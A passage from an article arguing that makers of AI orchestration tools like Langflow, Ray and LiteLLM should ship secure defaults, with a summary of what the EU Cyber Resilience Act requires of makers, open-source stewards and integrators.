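The case for having makers set secure defaults is that one decision takes effect everywhere, while thousands of operators would each have to find the same warning and act on it. Many don't, as the gateways with default master keys show. Makers also know the product far better than a data scientist who installs it in an afternoon, and experts can still change the defaults.

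Responsibility for each measure should fall to whoever can apply it. Makers control whether a tool requires a login from the first start, which addresses it listens on, and whether security fixes ship separately from other changes. They should get these right for people who never open the settings page. Makers don't control the Docker socket, outgoing traffic, key budgets or backups, and no default in Langflow could have protected the models in the example once the operator had mounted the socket.

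### What EU law requires of makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this division law. It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, makers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access, such as a login. They must also limit the attack surface and provide free security updates. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that makers generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years.

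A tool that logs every visitor in as superuser by default would be hard to reconcile with those rules. They still allow products that run their users' code, because the Act requires security appropriate to the risks. The Act also requires automatic security updates where applicable, with a way to opt out. After the malicious LiteLLM release, a gateway operator might have good reason to opt out.

Only the reporting duty in the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, a maker who learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The maker must also inform affected users. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the duty covers older products still on the market,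 and Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that it continues even after the maker stops supporting them. The duty could give operators earlier warnings than the KEV catalogue does, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to change an unsafe default before the end of 2027.

According to Orrick's summary of non-binding European Commission guidance from July 2026, open-source software that its maker gives away generally doesn't count as placed on the market. Neither does a free version that is almost identical to a paid one. A company that offers both has the full duties of a manufacturer for the paid version and the lighter duties of an open-source "steward" for the free one. The full rules can still apply if the maker uses free software to earn money from other products or services, but selling optional support is not enough to trigger them. How the Act treats Langflow, Ray or LiteLLM therefore depends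 on how IBM, Anyscale and LiteLLM's developers earn money from them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act usually doesn't cover software that runs only on the maker's own servers, so its rules may apply to the downloaded version of an orchestration tool but not to the hosted one. Container runtimes must pass stricter checks than most software because the Act lists them as "important" products.

A company that builds an open-source tool into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. It must take due care in choosing components and, according to NCSC Ireland, report exploited flaws in them once it confirms that its product is affected. A company that installs the free version of Langflow for its own staff is not a manufacturer and has no duties under the Act for that server. The person who put the server online may be the only one who checks whether it requires a login.
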